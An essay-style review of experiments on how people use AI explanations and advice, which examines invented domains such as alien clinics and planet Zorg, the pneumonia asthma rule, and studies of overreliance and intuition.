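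The policy succeeded with overreliers largely because the experimenters controlled when the AI was "uncertain". They labeled it uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the policy hid every wrong recommendation from the people most likely to accept it. In the earlier study, people under time pressure scored 0.51 without advice. Someone who always followed the AI would therefore gain about 0.10 if wrong advice were removed from a fifth of the cases. The measured gain over constant advice was 0.06. This estimates the benefit of a perfect warning of errors, and a real model's confidence is a much less reliable warning. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates of uncertainty may not be realistic, and that doctors would know if a probe used a fake patient.

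The participants who were not overreliers changed their behaviour according to the advice they saw. In the first experiment, they accepted 58% of second-best medicines but only 22% of wrong ones, as one would expect if they checked whether a recommendation worked and then stopped looking. In the second experiment, they accepted 18% of wrong recommendations with the random policy and 41% with the personalised one. Those with the swapped policy, who saw no wrong advice after the probes, relied on the advice more, worked faster and rated it the most helpful.

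Participants who start with no knowledge of alien medicine still form beliefs about the assistant within minutes, so an overreliance rate from a 20-minute session reflects the advice they happened to receive early on as well as their general tendency to overrely. Buçinca and Gajos of Harvard have done related work on adaptive assistance. The university's engineering school reports that, in this work, policies learned from data often let people and AI together outperform either alone.

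### Three properties of an explanation

The clinic's explanations always had the same form. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, kept the alien patients but varied the explanations, which were feature attributions. They wanted to predict which properties of an attribution suit which task before paying people to take part. With their method, XAIsim2real, they test many combinations on simulated users and then only the promising ones on real users.

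In the formulas below, *f* is the model, *x* is an alien's measurements, and *w* is the weights in the explanation. Each formula is a loss, so a lower value is better.

An explanation is sparse if it uses few inputs. The loss is the number of weights that are not zero:

sparsity loss = Σᵢ 1[*w*ᵢ ≠ 0]

An explanation is faithful if someone can reconstruct the model's output from it. For a model that outputs a number, the loss is the average squared difference between the output and the weighted sum of the inputs, over measurements *x′* close to *x*:

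faithfulness loss = E[(*f*(*x′*) − *w* · *x′*)²]

An explanation is robust if it changes little between similar aliens. The loss compares the change in the weights with the change in the measurements, and takes the largest ratio within a distance *r*:

robustness loss = max ‖*w* − *w′*‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖, where ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *r*

These properties can conflict. If the model uses different inputs for different aliens, a faithful explanation has to change from one alien to the next, so it can't be robust. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. Each was as faithful as its other requirements allowed, and the robust ones were the same for every alien.

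### Why the best property depends on the task

In the simulation task, participants diagnose an alien as healthy or sick. On one published screen, the alien's core temperature is 90, its glow 40, its antenna length 20 and its hearing 100, all out of 100. The weights are −0.13, −1, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying each reading, as a fraction of 100, by its weight and adding the results gives −0.117 − 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.5, or about 0.10. The total is positive, so the alien is healthy.

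Someone in a hurry might use only the two largest weights, for glow and antenna length, get −0.28, and call the alien sick. With a sparse explanation that gives only the weights for glow and hearing, the same person would get 0.10 from two multiplications and reach the right answer. The simulations therefore predicted that faithful and sparse explanations would work equally well without time pressure, and that sparse ones would work best under time pressure.

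In the counterfactual task, one measurement changes and participants say whether the alien's risk score will go up or down. One of the models adds rapid wiggles to a steady trend, for example 20*x* + 5 sin(20*x*) for a single trait. At *x* = 0.16 the curve slopes steeply downward, so a faithful explanation gives the trait a negative weight. But if *x* rises to 0.46, the score climbs from about 3 to about 10, because the trend outweighs the wiggle. A robust explanation shows the trend, so the simulations predicted it would work best.

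In the third task, participants judge whether a doctor used a forbidden trait, glow, in a diagnosis. A notice about a new law gives them the only outside fact they need. A sparse explanation may omit glow if its influence was small, making it look unused. Faithful explanations were expected to work best in this task.

### How well the predictions held

The simulated user was a small decision tree, at most two questions deep, that learned each task from ten examples. One version computed the whole weighted sum, and another used only the two largest weights. The researchers ran 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user. Ten showed differences between explanations, and the researchers chose four combinations to test on people. These four yielded 17 predicted differences, such as people detecting the use of glow better with faithful explanations than with sparse ones.

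They then recruited 287 people through Prolific, 156 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Each person did one task with one kind of explanation, which left a median of 10 people per condition. Participants studied ten aliens with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy, and then judged 30 more. Judging from the published screen, the timed version seems to have allowed about 14 seconds per alien.

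With all participants included, the tests confirmed 7 of the 17 predicted differences, including all three for the forbidden trait and none for simulation under time pressure. The researchers noticed that scores in some conditions fell into two clusters, one near perfect and one near chance, so they repeated the analysis with only the better-performing half of each condition. This second analysis confirmed 13 of the predicted differences.

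| Task | Predicted best explanation | Predicted differences | Confirmed in the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden trait | Faithful | 3 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Robust | 5 | 5 |
| Simulation | Faithful or sparse | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, timed | Sparse | 5 | 3 |

The second figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected people by the same scores they were comparing. Suppose half of the participants get 15 answers right with one explanation and half get 27, while everyone gets 21 with another. Both groups average 21, but the better halves score 27 and 21, so a difference in spread looks like a difference in success. Selecting by score also makes each group look more uniform than it is, so chance differences pass a significance test more easily, and it leaves only about five people per condition.

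There may still be a real pattern among people who understood how to use the explanation. To check, the researchers could have classified participants by the strategies they wrote down before the test, or by their answers to half of the test questions, and compared the groups on the other half. The time-pressure study had used a similar split. The figure of 13 describes only the better-performing half of those who passed the checks, or about 27% of the people recruited.

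Two other choices favoured the predictions. The researchers chose ten of the 30 test aliens because the simulated user had succeeded on them with the predicted best explanation, though they balanced these with ten on which it had failed and ten on which the explanation had made no difference. The statistical tests were also one-sided, so they could not show a significant difference in the direction opposite to the prediction. Nofshin and colleagues report no reversals in the scores, which is mildly reassuring with groups this small.

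The participants' written strategies show that a high score doesn't always mean they used the explanation. In the counterfactual task, some people with robust explanations ignored them and worked out from the ten examples which measurements raised the risk. The researchers suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which leaves more attention for the examples. Others looked for patterns that weren't there, and 11 people assumed normal ranges for alien traits. To measure how much the explanation itself contributes, an experimenter would need a group that sees the examples without it.

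### Removing the word "AI"

The screens in this study never mention an AI. The weights appear as "helpful information from the alien researcher". Nofshin and colleagues made this change because participants trust AI to different degrees, which could affect their answers regardless of what the explanation contained. Trust in AI is also a prior belief, but it concerns the source of the advice, so inventing the patients doesn't remove it.

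Removing the AI label may affect people's opinions of advice more than their decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes earlier research in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Nofshin and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, so the label might have made little difference to their results. But novices in an alien clinic are less able than radiologists to judge advice for themselves, so they might give more weight to its source.

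Replacing the AI with a researcher introduces other prior beliefs, because people expect a researcher to be an expert and perhaps to be honest about doubts. One participant wrote, "I would like to rely on the researcher's judgment", but hesitated because the explanation seemed to contradict the examples. Participants' beliefs about researchers may vary less than their beliefs about AI, which would still reduce the noise, but the study did not measure this.

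The change also means that participants in the simulation task diagnose the alien instead of predicting a machine's output, and the model's output is the alien's actual state of health. The study can therefore show which weights help people reach an answer, but not whether they would notice that an AI was wrong about a patient, or follow its advice because it came from an AI. Swaroop and colleagues kept the words "The AI recommends" on the screen, so their overreliance rates include the effects of any trust or distrust of AI that participants already had.

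Experimenters could vary the label instead of removing it. One study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) gave 303 people three short decision scenarios: one with no predictor, one with a human expert and one with an AI. In an alien clinic, all participants could receive the same weights, with half told they came from "an AI" and half told they came from "an alien researcher". Comparing the two groups would show how much the label matters. Experimenters could also keep the AI and tell everyone the same story about it. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), participants received a cover story about their AI assistant before supervising drones in a game. The researchers used the story to keep people engaged and help them picture the assistant's role, but a shared description might also make their expectations of it more alike.

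## Beliefs that an invented domain does not remove

Kuhl and colleagues write that every player of the Alien Zoo is a novice at feeding aliens, "eliminating the possibility of misconceptions or prior beliefs". This claim is too strong, because players who don't know what the aliens eat still have ideas about food, animals and how one thing affects another. A more defensible claim is that an invented domain removes prior knowledge of the subject but leaves people's general expectations and differences in skill. The remaining knowledge biases a comparison most when it helps one explanation more than another.

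### Words and names

Invented domains borrow most of their vocabulary, because nobody could read the questions if an experimenter invented every word. In the alien recipes and medicines, "coughing", "spices" and "antibiotics" keep their usual meanings. Someone who knows that antibiotics do nothing for a cold may hesitate over a rule that prescribes them for an alien with a sore throat.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, chose words more carefully. Her participants played doctors on the planet Zorg. One patient, Treda, had purple spots and sore minttels. Each patient had one recognisable symptom and one "blank" symptom, such as sore minttels, which made it harder to guess from experience whether the two had a common cause. The possible diagnoses were Tritchet's syndrome, Morad's disease and a Humel infection. These names are invented, but "syndrome" is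 a real word for a group of symptoms that occur together, so Tritchet's sounds like the natural diagnosis for a patient with two symptoms. Lombrozo varied which name belonged to the disease that caused both symptoms, so the association could not always favour the same answer.

Even a completely invented name can influence people. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked students to imagine reading food labels and to rate how harmful each additive was. The additives did not exist. All the names had 12 letters, but five were easy to pronounce (such as Magnalroxate) and five were hard (such as Hnegripitrom). In another study, students rated amusement-park rides with easy or hard names. One group rated how likely each ride was to make them sick, and the other how adventurous it would be. All the ratings ran from 1 to 7:

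| What students rated | Students | Easy names | Hard names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from additives, Study 1 | 20 | 3.70 | 4.12 |
| Harm from additives, Study 2 | 15 | 3.68 | 4.76 |
| Risk of sickness from rides | 19 | 3.02 | 4.35 |
| Adventurousness of rides | 16 | 3.06 | 4.04 |

Students in Study 2 also thought that the additives with hard names were newer, which partly accounted for the difference in perceived harm. Song and Schwarz conclude that people mistake ease of reading for familiarity, and familiarity for safety. If they are right, some drugs in an invented pharmacy will seem familiar even though nobody has heard of them.

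The samples were small, however, and the effect may be specific to those names. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* reports that the association did not reappear with newly constructed names, except in a study where the hard names also differed in length. The results depended strongly on which names the researchers used. An experimenter therefore can't make invented drugs neutral just by giving them all names that are easy to pronounce. Some invented words bring more to mind than others, as Glaze found with nonsense syllables. Athoxin, one of the alien antibiotics, is easy to say but sounds rather like "toxin".

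### Living things

People told that an animal is "alien" still rely on much of what they know about animals on Earth. In *Structured Imagination*, Thomas Ward (1994) asked students to imagine and draw animals from another planet. Most drew symmetrical creatures with eyes and legs. Students who were told that the animal had feathers were more likely to give it wings and a beak. People seem to start from an animal they know and change some of its details.

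Participants in the experiments on feature attributions did something similar with alien bodies. When Nofshin and colleagues collected their strategies after the ten worked examples, 11 of the 156 participants had made up ideal ranges for the aliens' traits. One wrote, "Glow is typically between 10-60; outside of this the alien is unhealthy." Humans have no normal glow, but they do have a normal temperature and pulse, which were also on the list of alien traits. The instructions had explained that a negative weight means more of a trait is worse for the alien. A trait with a negative weight therefore can't be too low, so these participants were relying on an idea of health that contradicted the explanation they were shown.

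The eleven people make up 7% of the sample, but the real number could be higher. The strategies in the researchers' table add up to 104, and one answer could count under several headings, so the table leaves out the answers of at least 52 people. One researcher also did all the sorting. Sixteen other people invented logical rules that fitted the ten examples, such as that an alien with a core temperature of 40 or more needs a glow of 40 or less. Nine looked for the highest or lowest measurements. Some of these strategies may come more from the examples than from beliefs about bodies, and a written answer rarely shows which.

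### The form of the rule

People also tend to expect a rule to be simple and steady, so that if some of a thing is good, more of it is better. Kuhl and colleagues anticipated this by making the Alien Zoo's rule change at six leaves of plant 2, a precaution they would not have needed if they had thought participants had no prior beliefs.

The precaution can also penalise reasonable guesses. Someone who tries two, three and four leaves of plant 2, and sees the pack grow faster each time, has understood most of the rule but is penalised for jumping to six. Participants who receive explanations are less affected, since the program can suggest going back to five. Some of the benefit of an explanation in such a world may therefore come from correcting an expectation that the designer deliberately made false. The test is fair if real users face similar surprises, as they do with medicines that are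 harmful in large doses, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the explanation would help where more really is better.

The opposite happened in Nofshin and colleagues' counterfactual task, where the risk score wiggled around a steady trend. One participant who ignored the robust explanations wrote that risk falls as pulse rate and skin moisture rise, and rises with the hearing score. This strategy treats each trait's effect as constant, which works well when the trend outweighs the wiggles but would fail if the score were mostly wiggles. Participants may therefore have scored well with robust explanations partly because the invented world happened to fit what they expected.

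Participants can also form beliefs during the test and then defend them. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have settled on a wrong idea early and then looked only for evidence that confirmed it. They suspect that this affected the control group more, since its members had less evidence to correct them. If so, part of the difference between the groups comes from explanations correcting bad early guesses. This is a real benefit, but it depends on how misleading the first few meals were.

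### The form of the explanation

In an invented domain, people can still tell how complicated an explanation is, and they strongly prefer simpler ones. In Lombrozo's first experiment, 48 students diagnosed aliens such as Treda, who had sore minttels and purple spots. Half the students learned that Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels and a Humel infection causes only the purple spots. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose Tritchet's alone over the combination of the other two.

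Of those who chose Tritchet's alone, 39% explained their choice by saying that one disease was more likely than two. But the story didn't say how common the diseases were. If they were all equally common and independent, Tritchet's alone would be more likely than the two-disease combination if each disease affected fewer than half of the aliens, but less likely if each affected more than half. Lombrozo considers it reasonable to assume that diseases are uncommon, but that assumption comes from knowledge of diseases on Earth.

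In later experiments, she told participants how many of the 750 aliens on Zorg had each disease, so the two-disease explanation could be the likelier one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 aliens have Tritchet's, 150 have Morad's and 150 have a Humel infection. If the last two occur independently, a fifth of a fifth of the population, or 30 aliens, have both. The combination is then three times as likely as Tritchet's, and someone who went by the frequencies would diagnose both diseases. Participants did not diagnose both until the combination was about four times as likely. In this example, Morad's and the Humel infection would each have to affect about 173 aliens for the combination to be that likely.

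Participants who chose a simple but unlikely diagnosis also tended to overestimate how common the disease was. Even when the experimenter supplies the facts in an invented domain, then, people may remember those facts in a way that suits the explanation they prefer. In the last experiment, where the frequencies made it clear that the complex explanation was more likely, participants could overcome their preference for the simple one.

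People therefore seem to prefer the simpler explanation partly as a substitute for a difficult probability calculation. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) tested this idea with similar alien diseases in two studies of 233 people each. In the first study, participants estimated how common each diagnosis was and how often it would produce the symptoms. They rated the one-disease explanation 36 points higher than the two-disease explanation on a 100-point scale, and about 27 points of that difference remained after adjustment for their estimates. In the second study, the story gave them this information as numbers. The preference persisted, but it was smaller when participants judged how probable each explanation was. Having the numbers made little difference when they judged how satisfying it was.

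An invented domain may therefore exaggerate the preference for simple explanations. A doctor who knows that two common illnesses often occur together has a reason to accept the more complicated diagnosis, but a participant reasoning about Zorg has little information beyond what the experimenter provides. This matters most when researchers ask people how convincing or satisfying an explanation is, because people can prefer a short explanation even if it describes the model badly. It matters less in a verification task, where answers are scored as right or wrong regardless of whether participants like a short set of rules.

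Researchers can't correct for the preference by subtracting a fixed number of points from the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared three causal structures with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects, as in Treda's case. It was modest when a single effect had either one cause or two that were jointly sufficient, and it reversed in the third structure. Small differences in wording also matter. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants thought the simpler explanation was more likely to produce the symptoms, while participants in an earlier study thought the opposite. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and attributed the difference to what each scenario implied about whether the causes acted independently.

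### Skill

An invented domain also does not remove differences in skill, which for feature attributions include skill at arithmetic as well as logic. In the study by Nofshin and colleagues, roughly half of the participants had a task that called for working out a whole weighted sum, but only 15 people described doing so. The researchers believe the amount of mental arithmetic made scores on that task noisier.

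Participants' skills can also determine which explanation scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who are comfortable with arithmetic score 90% with weights and 80% with rules, while everyone else scores 60% with weights and 75% with rules. If 70% of the sample are comfortable with arithmetic, the average is 81% with weights and 78.5% with rules. If only 30% are, it is 69% with weights and 76.5% with rules. Both results are correct, but each holds only for people like those in the sample, and a strict comprehension check changes who is in the sample.

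Nofshin and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they enjoyed maths problems and logic puzzles. Enjoyment is a rough guide to ability, and people who have just struggled with 30 aliens may enjoy puzzles less. A few short problems at the start, unrelated to aliens, would measure skill better. The experimenter could then give each explanation to equal numbers of strong and weak solvers and report the results for each group.

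### When a leftover belief changes the result

A belief that affects every explanation equally mostly makes a real difference between explanations harder to detect, as knowing the answers does in a familiar subject. Suppose people who use one explanation score 90% and people who use another score 80%, but 30% of each group ignore the explanation, rely on normal ranges, and score 50%. The averages become 78% and 71%, so the better explanation still has the higher average, but by 7 points instead of 10.

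The result can change if one explanation leads more people to fall back on their beliefs. If 40% ignore the better explanation and only 10% ignore the other, the average scores are 74% and 77%, so the better explanation ranks lower. That ranking is arguably fair, since an explanation that people ignore is not much use to them. But the ranking also depends on how often the belief is right. If normal ranges gave the correct answer 80% of the time, the same people would score 86% and 80%, and the better explanation would rank higher. The experimenter determines how often normal ranges work by writing the rules of the invented world, perhaps without thinking about it.

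In the study of alien patients, more people found a reasonable strategy when their explanation had the property that suited the task, so the number who relied on something else differed between explanations. Beliefs about names and colours are less of a problem, because the experimenter can spread the names and colours evenly across the explanations. Skill, the preference for simple explanations and the expectation of steady rules are harder to control for, because they concern the features in which explanations differ.

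### Checks a designer can run

The most direct check is to give some participants the questions without the explanation. With the alien recipes, these participants would see that it is snowing and that the machine recommends rice, but would not see the rules. If half of the correct answers are yes, they should score 50%. A higher score means they can guess some answers from general beliefs, or the questions contain clues.

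People who have beliefs about an invented domain can still average 50%, because opposite beliefs can cancel out. If half of the group think that glowing aliens are healthy and half think that they are ill, the average may be 50% although nobody is guessing. On 30 yes-or-no questions, guessing gives scores with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a much wider spread suggests that people are following some rule. If 32 out of 40 people say yes to the same question, when guessing would give about 20, they probably share a belief that leads them to that answer.

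In a learning game, the control group will improve with practice, so only its earliest choices are a clean measure of prior beliefs. Players in the Alien Zoo choose their first meal before they have had any feedback. If first meals contain one or two leaves of plant 4 much more or less often than the 29% expected from random choices, players arrived with preferences. The final scores in the first experiment can't show this, because everyone in the control group finished with the smallest possible pack. No belief helped them much, but a harmful belief could not have lowered their final score any further.

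Rotating the labels controls for beliefs about particular words. In the task about forbidden traits, glow was the forbidden trait for every participant, so any ideas people have about glowing aliens affected every question. If glow were forbidden for some participants and pulse rate or hearing for others, those ideas would remain but would no longer always apply to the forbidden trait. The experimenter has to be clear about what is rotating. Kuhl and colleagues shuffled the order of the five plant colours for each player. If each plant's effect stays with its colour, shuffling controls for a habit of starting with the first plant on the screen, but not for a belief that red plants are poisonous. If the effect stays with the position, shuffling controls for the belief but not the habit.

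Rotation works better with many labels than with two or three, because a single odd name matters less. The food-additive result did not reproduce with new names, which also suggests treating the labels as a sample in the analysis, as researchers do with participants. Otherwise, a result that depends on a few peculiar names can look general.

Written strategies can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to test for, such as the belief in an ideal range for glow. Participants should write them before the main test, so that they don't afterwards make up a tidy account of what they did. At least two people should sort the answers independently, as in Lombrozo's study, where two coders agreed on 96% of the students' justifications. But sixteen participants in the study of alien patients had no strategy to report, and others may follow a belief they can't put into words.

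Finally, an experimenter can put the same logic into a second story, as the alien recipe researchers did with medicine. If the results agree, beliefs about food or drugs are unlikely to have produced them, but participants may bring the same expectations about rules to both stories. A second story would be more informative if a suspected belief predicted the opposite result there. Song and Schwarz used this approach with amusement park rides. If students had simply disliked the hard-to-pronounce names, they should have rated those rides as more sickening but less adventurous. They rated them higher on both, which fits the idea that the names seemed unfamiliar. An experimenter could do the same with an alien clinic, where a high score means good health in one story and serious illness in the other. If an explanation helps only when higher is better, participants are probably relying partly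 on what they expect high numbers to mean.

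## Questions that need the participant's own knowledge

All of these checks are meant to keep participants' own beliefs out of their answers, but many explanations are meant to let people compare a model's reasons with what they know. A doctor who reads why a model classified a patient as safe to send home may recognise that the reason is medically wrong. A participant reading about an alien illness has nothing to compare the reason with. If an explanation is meant to help people find mistakes, an invented domain may remove the knowledge they need to find them.

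### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from the mid-1990s, in which researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

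The rule described the records correctly. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the researchers wanted a model that would help decide whom to admit, and for that purpose the rule was dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. The records show only the 5% and the 11%, so a model trained on them rates asthmatics as lower risk. If a hospital followed the model and sent them home, four times as many of them would die.

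The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which nobody could read and which had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthmatics, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model that gives each input a weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

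Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care, but they would investigate before removing either pattern.

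Noticing that the asthma rule was odd took much less knowledge than explaining it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, points out that nobody needs medical training to question the rule. The doctors explained why it probably held in the data. If the rule had been that aliens with a strong glow rarely die of swamp fever, participants would have had no reason even to question it.

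Whether the rule is a mistake also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which can reasonably assume that patients will keep receiving their usual treatment. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to choose the treatment. A person judging the rule therefore needs to know something about asthma, how hospitals treat it, and the decision the model will inform.

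### What an explanation can reveal without prior knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make a formal argument that supports the objection. They distinguish three things that a person might understand better with the help of an explanation:

- the true rule of the task, *f*, which gives the right answer *f*(*x*) for each input *x*
- the model's rule, *g*, which gives the model's prediction *g*(*x*)
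- the model's errors, *z*, where *z*(*x*) is 1 if *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ and 0 if they agree

In the pneumonia case, *f* is whether a patient would die if sent home, *g* is the model's prediction, and *z* is whether that prediction is wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and every quantitative measure of behaviour they know of concerns one of these three. Simulation and counterfactual tasks measure how well people understand *g*. Final decisions made with a machine's advice measure how well they understand *f*, and patterns of trust can show how well they understand *z*. When participants see the prediction and the question has only two possible answers, knowing *z* is equivalent to knowing *f*, because anyone who knows whether the prediction is wrong also knows the right answer.

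Common methods compute an explanation from the model alone. If participants can't see the prediction, the explanation can help them work it out, and so improve their understanding of *g*. If they can see it, they still have to judge whether it is right. Chen and colleagues assume that the model already gives the best prediction it can, so an explanation drawn from the model can't improve that prediction. A person who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than follow it, so a person and a model together can outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person contributes some knowledge.

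Their example reverses the usual alien experiment. An alien who can't read any human language has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with sports. But it still can't tell whether the article is about sports or whether the model has made a mistake.

People who know something about the task can use an explanation in two ways. They can judge whether an input is relevant, as when someone objects to a model that uses race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They can also judge whether the input has the right kind of effect, which is why the asthma rule looked wrong. Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for anything task-specific a person brings to these judgements, true or false.

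Intuitions can also mislead. In a model that detects fake hotel reviews, "Chicago" was an important word. The fake reviews in the data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood. Many people would dismiss the word as irrelevant, and if they rejected every prediction that relied on it, they could reject many correct ones. As with asthma, someone who is surprised by the pattern still has to work out whether it makes sense.

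The argument still leaves room for a test without prior knowledge. A participant who sees that the weights in an explanation almost cancel out can tell that the model came close to giving the other answer. This is a reason to check the case again, though not to reverse the prediction if the model is right more than half the time on close cases. The participant needs only the general expectation that close decisions are more often wrong.

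Some explanations also make an answer easy to verify. For example, if an AI's answer is that a maze has an exit, the explanation can show the route, and anyone can follow it. Participants could have found the route themselves, but the explanation saves them the search. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) classifies earlier studies by whether their explanations made verification possible, and concludes that explanations rarely enable people and AI together to outperform either alone. In the alien clinic, participants could verify answers using the rules on the screen instead of medical knowledge.

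### Disguising the inputs

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept some participants from using their intuitions about a familiar subject. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based only on age and education. They saw a prediction and an explanation that marked one of the two inputs as more important. For 106 of the 242 participants, the researchers renamed the inputs "feature A" and "feature B".

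Each participant judged eight invented people. Four were in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, and four were in their late forties and had only been to middle school. The researchers chose the predictions and explanations by hand, so that half the predictions fitted the belief that education matters more than age and half contradicted it.

Participants agreed with 71% of the predictions when the inputs were disguised and with 54% when they were not. Chen and colleagues conclude that people without intuitions tend to rely on the machine. They call this over-reliance, but the people in the profiles were invented and had no true incomes, so the experiment can't show whether agreeing was a mistake. By their own argument, someone who knows nothing should agree every time.

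The difference also depends on how many predictions contradict common sense. Among the 136 participants who saw the real names, 70 believed, as the researchers had assumed, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often those 70 agreed, using the young graduate as the example. The predictions were reversed for the older people with little schooling.

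| Prediction for the young graduate | Highlighted input | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50,000 | Education | 91% |
| More than $50,000 | Age | 84% |
| Less than $50,000 | Age | 25% |
| Less than $50,000 | Education | 22% |

Participants who saw the names agreed with about 87% of the predictions that fitted their beliefs and 24% of those that did not. Half of the predictions were believable. If roughly three-quarters had been, overall agreement would have matched the 71% for disguised inputs. With an even larger share, hiding the names would have made people *less* likely to agree. Most of a good model's predictions are believable, so hiding the names may not increase agreement with them.

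The explanation itself had a small effect. When the prediction was believable, highlighting education instead of age raised agreement by 7 percentage points, or ten answers out of 140, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.017). When the prediction was not believable, changing the highlighted input made a difference of only four answers. The much larger differences between believable and unbelievable predictions resemble belief bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these differences can't be attributed to the explanation, because people would probably have rejected the unbelievable predictions without it.

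Disguising the names may not have removed every intuition. Chen and colleagues say only that it should have limited participants' intuitions, especially about which input matters. Participants may still have expected a higher value of feature A to go with a higher income, as players of the Alien Zoo may expect more leaves to be better. The people who saw the real names had also just answered questions about how age and education affect income. Stating their beliefs may have made them hold those beliefs more firmly, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

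### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Hiding the names changes what participants know but not the cases. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, instead compared two real topics. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other was to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about one of the topics, presumably reoffending.

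The main experiments had 782 participants for reoffending and 561 for trees. Each person judged 32 cases, on some of which the model was confident and on others not. They made a first prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. A control group saw no explanation. The other groups saw one of four kinds:

- feature importance, which shows how much the model relies on each input
- feature contribution, which shows how much each input influenced the prediction at hand
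- nearest neighbours, which are similar cases
- a counterfactual explanation

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and helped them calibrate their trust, so that they followed the model when it was right and not when it was wrong. In the exit survey, Wang and Yin tested understanding with questions that had right answers and also asked people how well they thought they understood the model.

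In the unfamiliar subject, many of the explanations met none of the three criteria. In the familiar one, feature contribution met more of them than the other kinds of explanation did, according to the abstract of *Are Explanations Helpful?*. *Guided By AI* (2024) summarises the benefits of feature contribution as awareness of the model's uncertainty and better-calibrated trust. A later article on the same research, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments with models of different complexity. It reports the same contrast between the two subjects and finds that feature contribution kept its advantage in the familiar one even when the model was complex.

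Counterfactual explanations did not seem to help participants calibrate their trust even in the familiar subject, although many researchers think people naturally explain decisions this way. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the wider findings on two kinds of "human-friendly" explanation, contrastive and selective, as inconsistent.

Chen and colleagues' argument roughly predicts the poor results for trees on trust, but not on understanding. The alien recipes show that an explanation can teach a person with no prior knowledge how a model works. However, the argument is about what a person could learn by using all the information rationally, and real participants may not manage that. An explanation that lists unfamiliar measurements is hard to remember, and participants took the survey after 32 cases.

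Besides how much participants know about them, the two subjects also differ in their inputs, models and patterns in the data, any of which could make an explanation more or less useful. Participants reported how much they thought they knew, which is not the same as expertise. Many people have opinions about who reoffends, and some are wrong. The experiments show that results from one subject may not carry over to another, but they can't establish how much of the difference is due to knowledge.

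In an invented domain, no participant starts with knowledge of the subject. An explanation that fails to improve trust there may still improve it among people who know the subject they are judging.

### Teaching the knowledge first

Defenders of invented domains can reply that an experimenter can teach participants some of the knowledge they need. In an alien version of the pneumonia case, participants might first read in a short manual that aliens with weak lungs often die of swamp fever, and that hospitals therefore treat them first. They would then review a model that recommends which aliens to send home and has learned that weak lungs lower the risk. Participants who understood the manual would have a reason to object to the model.

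Unlike Wang and Yin's design, this one lets the experimenter decide at random who receives the knowledge. Half of the participants would read the manual and half would read something irrelevant. Within each half, some would see the model's reasons and the others only its recommendations. If Chen and colleagues are right, the reasons should help people find the mistake only if they have read the manual. To use invented numbers, people without the manual might recognise 50% of the unsafe recommendations whether or not they saw the reasons, while those with it might recognise 60% without the reasons and 85% with them. The 25-point gain would measure how much the explanation helps people who know the relevant fact.

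The test also needs good rules, because a participant who objects to everything will catch every planted mistake. Someone who flags 90% of the bad rules and 80% of the good ones has learned little. Some of the good rules should look wrong at first, as "Chicago" did, so that participants have to decide whether a surprising reason is a mistake or something new to learn.

Experimenters can also state a norm, which requires even less teaching. Nofshin and colleagues told participants that a law forbids using an alien's glow in a diagnosis. This norm differs from a fact about the illness because a diagnosis that uses glow can break the law and still be correct. Chen and colleagues' example of race and reoffending can involve both facts and norms, since a person may think that using race makes the prediction less accurate, that it is unjust, or both.

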